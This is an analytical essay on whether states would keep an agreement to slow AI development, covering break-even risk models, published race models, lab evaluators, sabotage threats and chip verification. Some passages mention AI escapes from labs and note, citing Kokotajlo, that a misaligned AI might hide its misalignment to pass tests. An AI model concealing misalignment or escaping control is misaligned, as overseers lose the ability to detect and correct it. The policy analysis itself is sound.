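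Even then, a state's beliefs about its own project matter more than its beliefs about its rival's. When *r* is 30 percent, raising the rival-risk estimate by 10 points raises the break-even risk by only 2.4 points. Lowering the own-risk estimate by 10 points brings the state 10 points closer to cheating, about four times the effect.

Suspicion can make a state cheat even if it thinks both projects carry the same risk. Setting *c* equal to *p* and solving again gives a break-even risk of (*W* + *rD*) / [*W* + (1 − *r*)*L* + *rD*].

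| Believed chance that the rival is racing | Break-even risk for a state with no belief gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% |

A state that is certain its rival will finish an equally dangerous project gains nothing by holding back, because the world will run the same risk anyway. The Lowy Institute commentary on the "suicide region" uses this reasoning to conclude that "the rational move is to ignore the risk". The conclusion follows only if the state is certain its rival will finish. A state that thinks its rival is as likely to comply as to cheat should still hold back if it puts the risk at 30 percent.

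A state that fears its rival will lose control of its AI is more tempted to cheat, but it also gains more from a verified agreement. Suppose that inspections lower a state's estimate of the chance that its rival has a secret project from 30 percent to 5 percent. For a state that thinks its rival is careful, the expected loss from complying falls from 54 to 9, a gain of 45. For one that thinks its rival is reckless, it falls from 150 to 25, a gain of 125. The second state's break-even risk also falls from 25 percent to 12.5 percent, so if it puts its own risk at 20 percent, it would race without inspections but comply with them. An official who warns that China or the United States is bound to lose control of its AI is therefore giving a good reason to accept intrusive inspections at home in return for inspections of that rival.

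Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model built at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In every version of their game, a country wants to speed up if it believes its rival will, so cooperation is more likely to last if each can credibly show that it is holding back.

### One optimistic state is enough

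When any of several states can race alone, the least cautious decides the outcome for all. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. If each member of a group makes an honest but imperfect judgment about whether to act, someone will act too often, even if the group's errors cancel out on average.

Suppose that the true risk is 20 percent for every state and that the states' estimates follow a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 7 points. About two-thirds of them will then fall between 13 and 27 percent, and there is no average bias. If the break-even risk is 10 percent, a state cheats when its estimate falls more than 10/7, or 1.43, standard deviations too low. This happens about 8 percent of the time. If five states make independent estimates, the chance that at least one of them cheats is:

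- 1 − 0.923⁵ ≈ 33 percent

The states that cheat will have estimated their own risk at about 7 percent on average, roughly a third of the true figure, even though states in general are not overconfident.

A modest bias makes the problem much worse. If states' estimates of their own risk average 15 percent instead of 20, each state cheats about 24 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five cheats rises to 74 percent. If penalties lower the break-even risk to 5.7 percent and estimates are unbiased, each state cheats only about 2 percent of the time, and at least one of five cheats about 10 percent of the time.

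The 33 percent figure probably overstates the danger from five states at any one moment, because their errors would not be independent. Governments read much of the same research and recruit from the same small field. If they all made exactly the same error, five states would be no more likely to produce a cheater than one. It may also be that only two states could build a superintelligence in secret, in which case the figure is 15 percent.

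On the other hand, a state's new leaders can reconsider a decision to comply. Five successive governments in one country would give the same 33 percent if each made an independent estimate. States also differ in how much they want dominance and how much they fear catastrophe, so some will have a higher break-even risk. The state most likely to cheat may be one that is both fairly optimistic and fairly ambitious, rather than the most optimistic or the most ambitious.

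### What published models assume about beliefs

Researchers have published mathematical models of AI races since at least 2013. Many of these models include uncertainty, but usually about who is ahead and seldom about how dangerous the AI is.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model in which several teams, each with some level of capability, choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each team also has some degree of enmity toward the others. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

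In the paper's model, information can, surprisingly, make the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity, and a range of possible capabilities as wide as the range of safety levels, the formulas give a 50 percent risk of disaster when neither team knows how capable either of them is. The risk rises to 67 percent when each team knows only its own capability, and is the same when both teams know both capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has to cut corners to win, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind risks losing if it is very cautious.

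Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, adapt this model to two states and add luck, so that the state with the higher score doesn't always win. They find that making capabilities public is less risky than letting each state know only its own, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart and harder when they learn that they are close, but the first effect is usually larger. This matters for inspections because they would reveal something about each side's capability as well as its compliance.

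In both models, a player that chooses a safety level knows exactly what risk it is running. A team can be wrong about whether it is ahead, but it can't choose a safety level of 0.8 and believe it has chosen 0.98. Neither model lets a player decline to build the AI, so neither can show whether fear of losing control would make a state keep an agreement.

Stafford and colleagues model when states deploy a risky technology rather than wait to learn how to minimise its risks. In their model, a state that is behind will cut corners only if the two states are highly adversarial and it is fairly close to the leader. They also find that states may respond to safer technology by taking more chances with it, which can reduce or even reverse the benefit. In an extreme example based on the break-even calculation, a new method lowers the true risk from 20 percent to 8, and every state knows it. States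 with a break-even risk of 10 percent would then stop complying, and the world would be more dangerous even though each project was safer.

The RAND model explicitly includes the perceived loss from a catastrophe. Two countries choose between steady and accelerated development of human-level general AI, and only one can get it first. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a steady country has a 20 percent chance of beating an accelerating one. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24. If the shared loss is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 24, they are in a coordination game, which works like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

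Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same cost, which they list as a limitation of their model. Suppose instead that one country puts the cost at 10 and the other at 40. The confident country accelerates whatever its rival does. The frightened country then does better by accelerating too, since it will bear the shared cost either way and can at least improve its chance of coming first. One overconfident country is therefore enough to start a race that the other never wanted. This result depends on the model's assumption that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues also identify as a simplification.

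In Roussel and colleagues' model, a racing state has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they consider, their formulas imply that a state will pause alongside a pausing rival once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, catastrophe must be about 8.9 times as bad. In the model of cheating above, a 15 percent risk deters a state from cheating only if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, even if the rival is sure to comply. This threshold is higher than 1.6 because a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still go on to win safely, so it gives up much less than a state that signs a lasting ban.

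The formulas also suggest that the state that is behind is more likely to cheat. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 90 percent of the time when both race or both pause. It will always pause if its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The state that is behind will pause only if catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Overconfidence by the weaker state is therefore the greater threat to an agreement. However, lowering the 15 percent isn't enough to represent an overconfident state in this model, because that number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing.

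Other models show why secrecy makes restraint fragile. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change their speed at any time. The chance of a disaster that would end both companies' profits rises as the more advanced of their AIs gets further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the companies always race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

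Both companies in this model know the risk, so it doesn't cover overconfidence either. An overconfident company would act as if a high risk were low, and its rival could not count on the shared fear that makes restraint stable. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when each company's newest work stays hidden for a time, because a cheater can build a larger lead before the other responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. When they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

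*Against racing to AGI* uses tables of payoffs in place of a full model, and its authors say that only the order of the numbers matters. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They then revise the table in steps:

- The risks of catastrophe lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1.
- Doubts about whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3.
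- The benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

The result is a trust dilemma. But a state that races in secret while others comply is racing alone, and the authors keep the value of racing alone at 4 when they consider the risks of catastrophe. They lower it only when they question the size of the prize, although they question it partly because a very fast jump in ability would make loss of control more likely. As with Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a government confident enough to value racing alone above mutual restraint would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

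The paper also argues that racing can be self-fulfilling, because it convinces a rival that it has to race as well. A secret project avoids this unless the rival discovers or suspects it. Then *r* rises, and so does the rival's break-even risk.

### When accurate beliefs do not deter

Even if every government estimated the risk accurately, states might still break an agreement, because their leaders could prefer the risk to defeat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn, as Rendall and colleagues do, about officials who would tolerate a double-digit risk, and compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They don't assume that these officials would be misinformed. They think a state that let AI automate AI research at full speed would probably lose control, but they still expect the prospect of dominance to tempt states to try it.

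In the model of cheating, leaders who think this way regard domination by a rival as no better than losing control, so *D* rises from 100 to 900. With a 30 percent chance that the rival is racing, the break-even risk becomes 37 percent and no longer depends on how careful the rival is. A state that correctly puts its own risk at 20 percent will cheat if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival is cheating. If *D* were still 100, and the state thought its rival just as likely as itself to lose control, it would cheat only if it put that chance above about 38 percent.

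Explaining the dangers of AI to such leaders would do little good, because they already understand them. Evidence that the rival was complying could still change their decision, because if *r* is 0, the break-even risk returns to 10 percent however much they dread defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt without verification to fail because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on.

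They would like governments to tolerate a risk of no more than about three in a million, the limit that one disputed account attributes to Arthur Compton during the Manhattan Project. If cheating would go undetected and the state trusted its rival, a state with that limit would be acting as if losing control were more than 330,000 times as bad as dominance was good. The ordinary overconfidence that psychologists measure would almost never lead such a state to cheat. If its true risk were 20 percent, it would have to underrate that risk by a factor of more than 60,000 before it cheated.

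Fear could also make governments write a stricter agreement without removing their reasons to break it. An agreement might limit how capable AI systems can be rather than ban all progress, and frightened governments would choose a lower limit than confident ones. But each would still gain some power over the others by slightly exceeding it.

A second invented example makes the argument precise. Let *x* be the capability of the most advanced AI anywhere. It brings each state a benefit of *bx* and exposes each to a danger that costs *kx*²/2, which grows faster than the benefit. A state that is ahead of its rival also gains *a* for each unit of its lead. Then:

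- the best limit for both states together = *b*/*k*
- the best level for a state that cheats = (*b* + *a*)/*k*
- the cheater's gain = *a*²/(2*k*)

With *b* at 10, *a* at 4 and *k* at 1, the states agree on a limit of 10, and a cheater would gain 8 by going to 14. If they learn that AI is twice as dangerous, so that *k* is 2, they lower the limit to 5, but a cheater would still gain 4 by going to 7. Each state therefore has a reason to cheat even when both know exactly how dangerous AI is.

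Even so, fear has halved the temptation to cheat, so a smaller penalty would outweigh it. The cheater also stops at 7, well below the limit of 10 that the states would have allowed if they had been less afraid. Some governments might keep the agreement anyway, since states sometimes honour commitments they could profit from breaking.

The argument also assumes that a small lead is worth something. If only a superintelligence would bring a lasting advantage, a cheater would have to go far past the limit and face a large risk of losing control, and the break-even calculation would apply again. Small violations are more worrying under an agreement that lets AI advance close to the point where control becomes doubtful. If rivals answered one violation with another, they could pass that point even though no government had decided that a large risk was worth taking.

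## Can the error be corrected, or an agreement made to hold despite it?

A state that puts the risk of losing control of its own AI at 5 percent when the true figure is 20 might comply with an agreement if someone corrected its estimate. It might also comply without correction, if inspections, penalties or the threat of attack made cheating unattractive even at 5 percent.

### Training officials and consulting past failures

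Training makes forecasters somewhat more accurate. In the Good Judgment Project, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave volunteers about an hour of instruction, which included looking up how often similar events had happened. Over four years, the trained volunteers' error scores were 6 to 11 percent lower than untrained volunteers' scores. The two-minute exercise that Friedman gave officials cut their error by about 6 percent. Gains of this size might be enough for a state whose estimate is just under its break-even risk, but probably not for one whose estimate is a quarter of the true figure.

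The skill also may not transfer, so officials who learn to forecast elections well could still be overconfident about AI. In a 1980 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback. Their calibration improved a lot, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. But it carried over only modestly to some other tasks and not at all to two more.

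A government could instead adjust its officials' probability estimates without changing their minds. Going by Friedman's surveys, a leader would treat an official's "10 percent" as 32 percent. But a correction based on questions about defence spending and ceasefires might be badly wrong for questions about AI.

Past failure rates can also replace a project's own forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that rail projects cost on average 45 percent more than planners had predicted, and the British Treasury tells departments to raise their estimates to allow for such overruns. The same method would lower confidence in AI projects. Suppose a laboratory has built 20 systems and never lost control of one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a short record when one knows nothing else, gives the next system a 1 in 22 chance of failure, or 4.5 percent. An estimate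 of 2 percent would require 48 systems without a failure. Both estimates assume that the next system resembles the earlier ones, which a superintelligence would not.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI models or study their inner workings. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information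 and ask for delays.

These arrangements are too new to have a track record, but earlier reviews had some effect. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. An outsider can therefore change what a developer writes about its risk, though this doesn't show that anyone at the company became more worried. In a pilot study, METR examined four developers' most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. METR designed the exercise to be repeated and to assess whole companies.

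The comparison with bank examiners is less encouraging than Anthropic may have intended. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had legal powers that METR lacks, yet when the bank failed in 2023 it had 31 open warnings from them, about three times as many as similar banks.

### Joint tests and incident channels

Assessors at American companies tell Washington little about Chinese AI. If the United States and China tested each other's models with the same questions, each would get comparable estimates for both countries. Nuclear testing provides a good precedent. American officials had long accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. In 1988 each country's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 both countries ratified the treaty containing the limit. But both sides know how to define an explosion's yield, while nobody has a settled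 way to measure whether an AI would try to escape.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could also narrow the belief gap if each side used it to report its own failures. A government that hears only about foreign accidents will tend to think that accidents are a foreign problem. Self-reporting matters because an AI that escaped inside a Chinese or American laboratory might leave no trace abroad, whereas Swedish instruments detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident. Channels also fail when one side doesn't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

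### What simulations teach

Leaders can't practise losing control of a real superintelligence, but they can simulate it in role-playing exercises such as Intelligence Rising, where teams represent governments and AI companies as AI grows more powerful. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between the teams made the simulated world less stable. Players often tried to manage the danger through international agreements, but had trouble making them hold. Good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

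The evidence from the game comes from what facilitators noticed, not from comparing players' risk estimates before and after playing. The designers also decide how dangerous the game's AI is, so a player who loses control of it has mostly learned what the designers believe. A confident minister could reply that their own country's laboratory is better at controlling AI than the game assumes.

Simulations can still influence leaders. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, took part in a secret 1983 war game called Proud Prophet, in which attempts at limited nuclear war ended in general destruction. Paul Bracken, another participant, says the game led the Reagan administration to drop several ideas about fighting such a war. But all the participants already accepted that the other side's missiles would work.

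### Why a secret project escapes

Most of these checks stop working once a state has decided to cheat, so they have to take effect before then. A cheating state will not invite METR into a laboratory that it denies having, submit the laboratory's models for joint tests, or report an accident there through the incident channel. Training and simulations can still help after the decision, because officials keep what they learned.

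A secret project could at least assess its own risks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. That would help counter project heads' tendency to defend what they started. But the team would still answer to leaders who had already chosen to break an agreement.

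### When a failure counts as a correction

Visible failures sometimes change behaviour, as the escapes of July 2026 did at Anthropic and OpenAI, but governments and industries can also explain them away, as they did with nuclear accidents. To tell whether they are learning from a failure or explaining it away, officials could write down before a test how likely they think the safeguards are to hold and what result would make them stop.

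Suppose a state's officials are 90 percent sure that their AI system's safeguards fail once in 100 tests, and see a 10 percent chance that the safeguards fail once in five. A single failure should reduce their confidence in the lower rate from 90 to 31 percent. If they dismiss the failure as bad luck and stay at 90 percent, they have not corrected their overconfidence. Ten tests without a failure after that first one should raise their confidence from 31 to 79 percent.

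That recovery is justified only if a dangerous system would have failed the tests. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that a misaligned AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. If such a system would pass every test, ten passes are no evidence of safety, and the officials should stay at 31 percent. For the same reason, a laboratory can't assume that fixing each problem as it appears will keep the system under control.

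A government that has fully corrected its error will respond to a rival's failure by worrying more about its own project too, to the extent that the two projects use similar methods.

### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

The threat of sabotage can deter even a government that is certain its AI would obey, because it gains nothing from a project that it expects others to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers will attack any rival project that seems likely to produce a superintelligence, creating a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The attacks would escalate from spying to secretly spoiling training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres, and finally to missiles or threats against other targets.

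The threat of sabotage depends on how likely the attacker thinks its rival is to lose control of its AI. The break-even model uses invented numbers, in which a state suffers a harm of 900 if its rival loses control and 100 if the rival keeps control and dominates it. A state that sees a 10 percent chance of the rival losing control expects a harm of 180 from the rival's finished project, while a state that sees a 50 percent chance expects 500. If sabotage has a 60 percent chance of working and would bring a harm of 200 through retaliation and the risk of war, it would prevent an expected harm of 108 for the first state and 300 for the second, so only the second would attack.

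A state that trusts its own engineers and distrusts its rival's is more willing to cheat on an agreement but also more willing to punish cheating, so its distrust may help to enforce the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The most confident state may be the first to cheat, but whether it gets away with cheating depends on its most frightened rival.

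There are two reasons not to expect too much from this. If a state thinks domination by its rival is as bad as losing control, it will attack regardless of what it thinks of the rival's safeguards, so distrusting them more than its own doesn't make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to assuming this, since they say either outcome would threaten the state's survival. The threat of attack also deters a cheater only if the cheater expects it to be carried out. A government that considers its own project obviously safe may assume that its rivals can see this too, and so underestimate how much they want to stop it.

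### Can states see enough, and stop in time?

A state cannot usefully threaten to sabotage a project it has not found. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that even open projects would be hard to judge. Counting chips and data centres can miss better algorithms, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong, relatively inexpensive model. Progress might come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow, and the work might be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its methods.

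False alarms are a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has a secret project, and that intelligence agencies would raise an alarm in 80 percent of cases where the project existed and 10 percent of cases where it did not. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the project is real is only about 30 percent, so a state that attacked on every alarm would usually attack something harmless.

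Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not act on espionage alone. They also hope AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets, though they call this speculative. An agreement banning large unregistered data centres would also help, because inspectors would then have to find out whether a hidden site exists, which is easier than judging how close its occupants are to superintelligence.

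Escalation is the harder objection. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side wants to attack first because it fears the other is about to. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that no clear line separates acceptable AI from a threat to survival, so a state could creep forward without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Attacks could also start small, so that each one showed how serious the attacker was and left time to negotiate.

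Delaney puts rough numbers on the theory, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

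Multiplied together, these estimates give about 25 percent. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat that seems likely to work at every step can still probably fail overall. Delaney also thinks verification is crucial to whether such a standoff could last without someone attempting a secret breakout.

### How Plan A handles a secret Chinese project

The most detailed study of secret racing under an agreement is part of *Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development together, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

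Kokotajlo thinks that, under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. The deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) does not rely on either government believing this. Each side assumes the other will cheat as much as it can. The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to data centres the other side can audit. Kokotajlo's group expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a military AI project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

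AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so a secret project with few chips would progress slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the chips, the final run of rapid self-improvement would take about six times as long (plausibly 3.5 to 8 times). If another tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the chips would need 36 years for what would otherwise take one. In the scenario's covert branch, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million. The plan also lets AI improve mainly through more chips rather than better algorithms, because a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips.

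Hiding that many chips is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Inspectors would therefore start out unsure about as many chips as the whole covert project would use.

The secret project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both below 10 percent and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. One reader objected that China would benefit anyway, because the agreement would slow America down. But China would get that benefit just by complying, and cheating would put it at risk.

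A better objection is that poor odds don't deter anyone if failure carries no penalty. Suppose dominance is worth 100, and a government is certain that it could control what it built. A 10 percent chance of success is then worth 10 to it. If the project also has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter cheating. Under Plan A the penalty would be large, because each side would put new data centres where the other could destroy them, and a country that broke the deal would lose much of its own computing power.

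Critics doubt that governments would accept this or that it would be stable. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman (not the scholar who surveyed officials) warns that such hostages invite a first strike during a false alarm, since each side must use its computers or lose them. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of an AI emergency might come from a panel of experts who disagree. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. A member of the Plan A team replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, and invited critics to propose a better one.

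Friedman also argues that inspections can't save a deal if one side finds its benefits unacceptable. The people who proposed the plan estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that it would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. A collapse would matter a great deal if a secret project needed eight years and had already been running for seven, and less if it needed decades.

A better algorithm may be the greatest danger to an agreement. One commenter on a discussion of the scenario by the AI Futures Project imagined that researchers had found a way to run a superintelligence on few chips, and that both governments knew it. Each could then run one without the other finding out, so verification would no longer compensate for overconfidence. Only fear of their own AI would hold them back, and the commenter thought that holding back would require much more conviction than signing the agreement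 had.

Another commenter preferred dismantling the chip industry and thought that countries frightened enough to do so would not want a secret project. A strict ban is easier to inspect, but Kokotajlo replied that 100,000 hidden chips might bring a large advantage if everyone else had stopped, whereas they would bring little under Plan A, where everyone else has millions.

### Britain's proposed compact

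The Manchester Compact, which Burnham wants to negotiate during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure could build the record of failures that governments need to calibrate their estimates. Independent checks could extend to Chinese laboratories and more American ones, if their governments agreed. But the G20 works by consensus, its declarations are not binding, and the four aims include no penalty for a state that hides a project. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may ask other countries to accept checks that it does not yet require at home.
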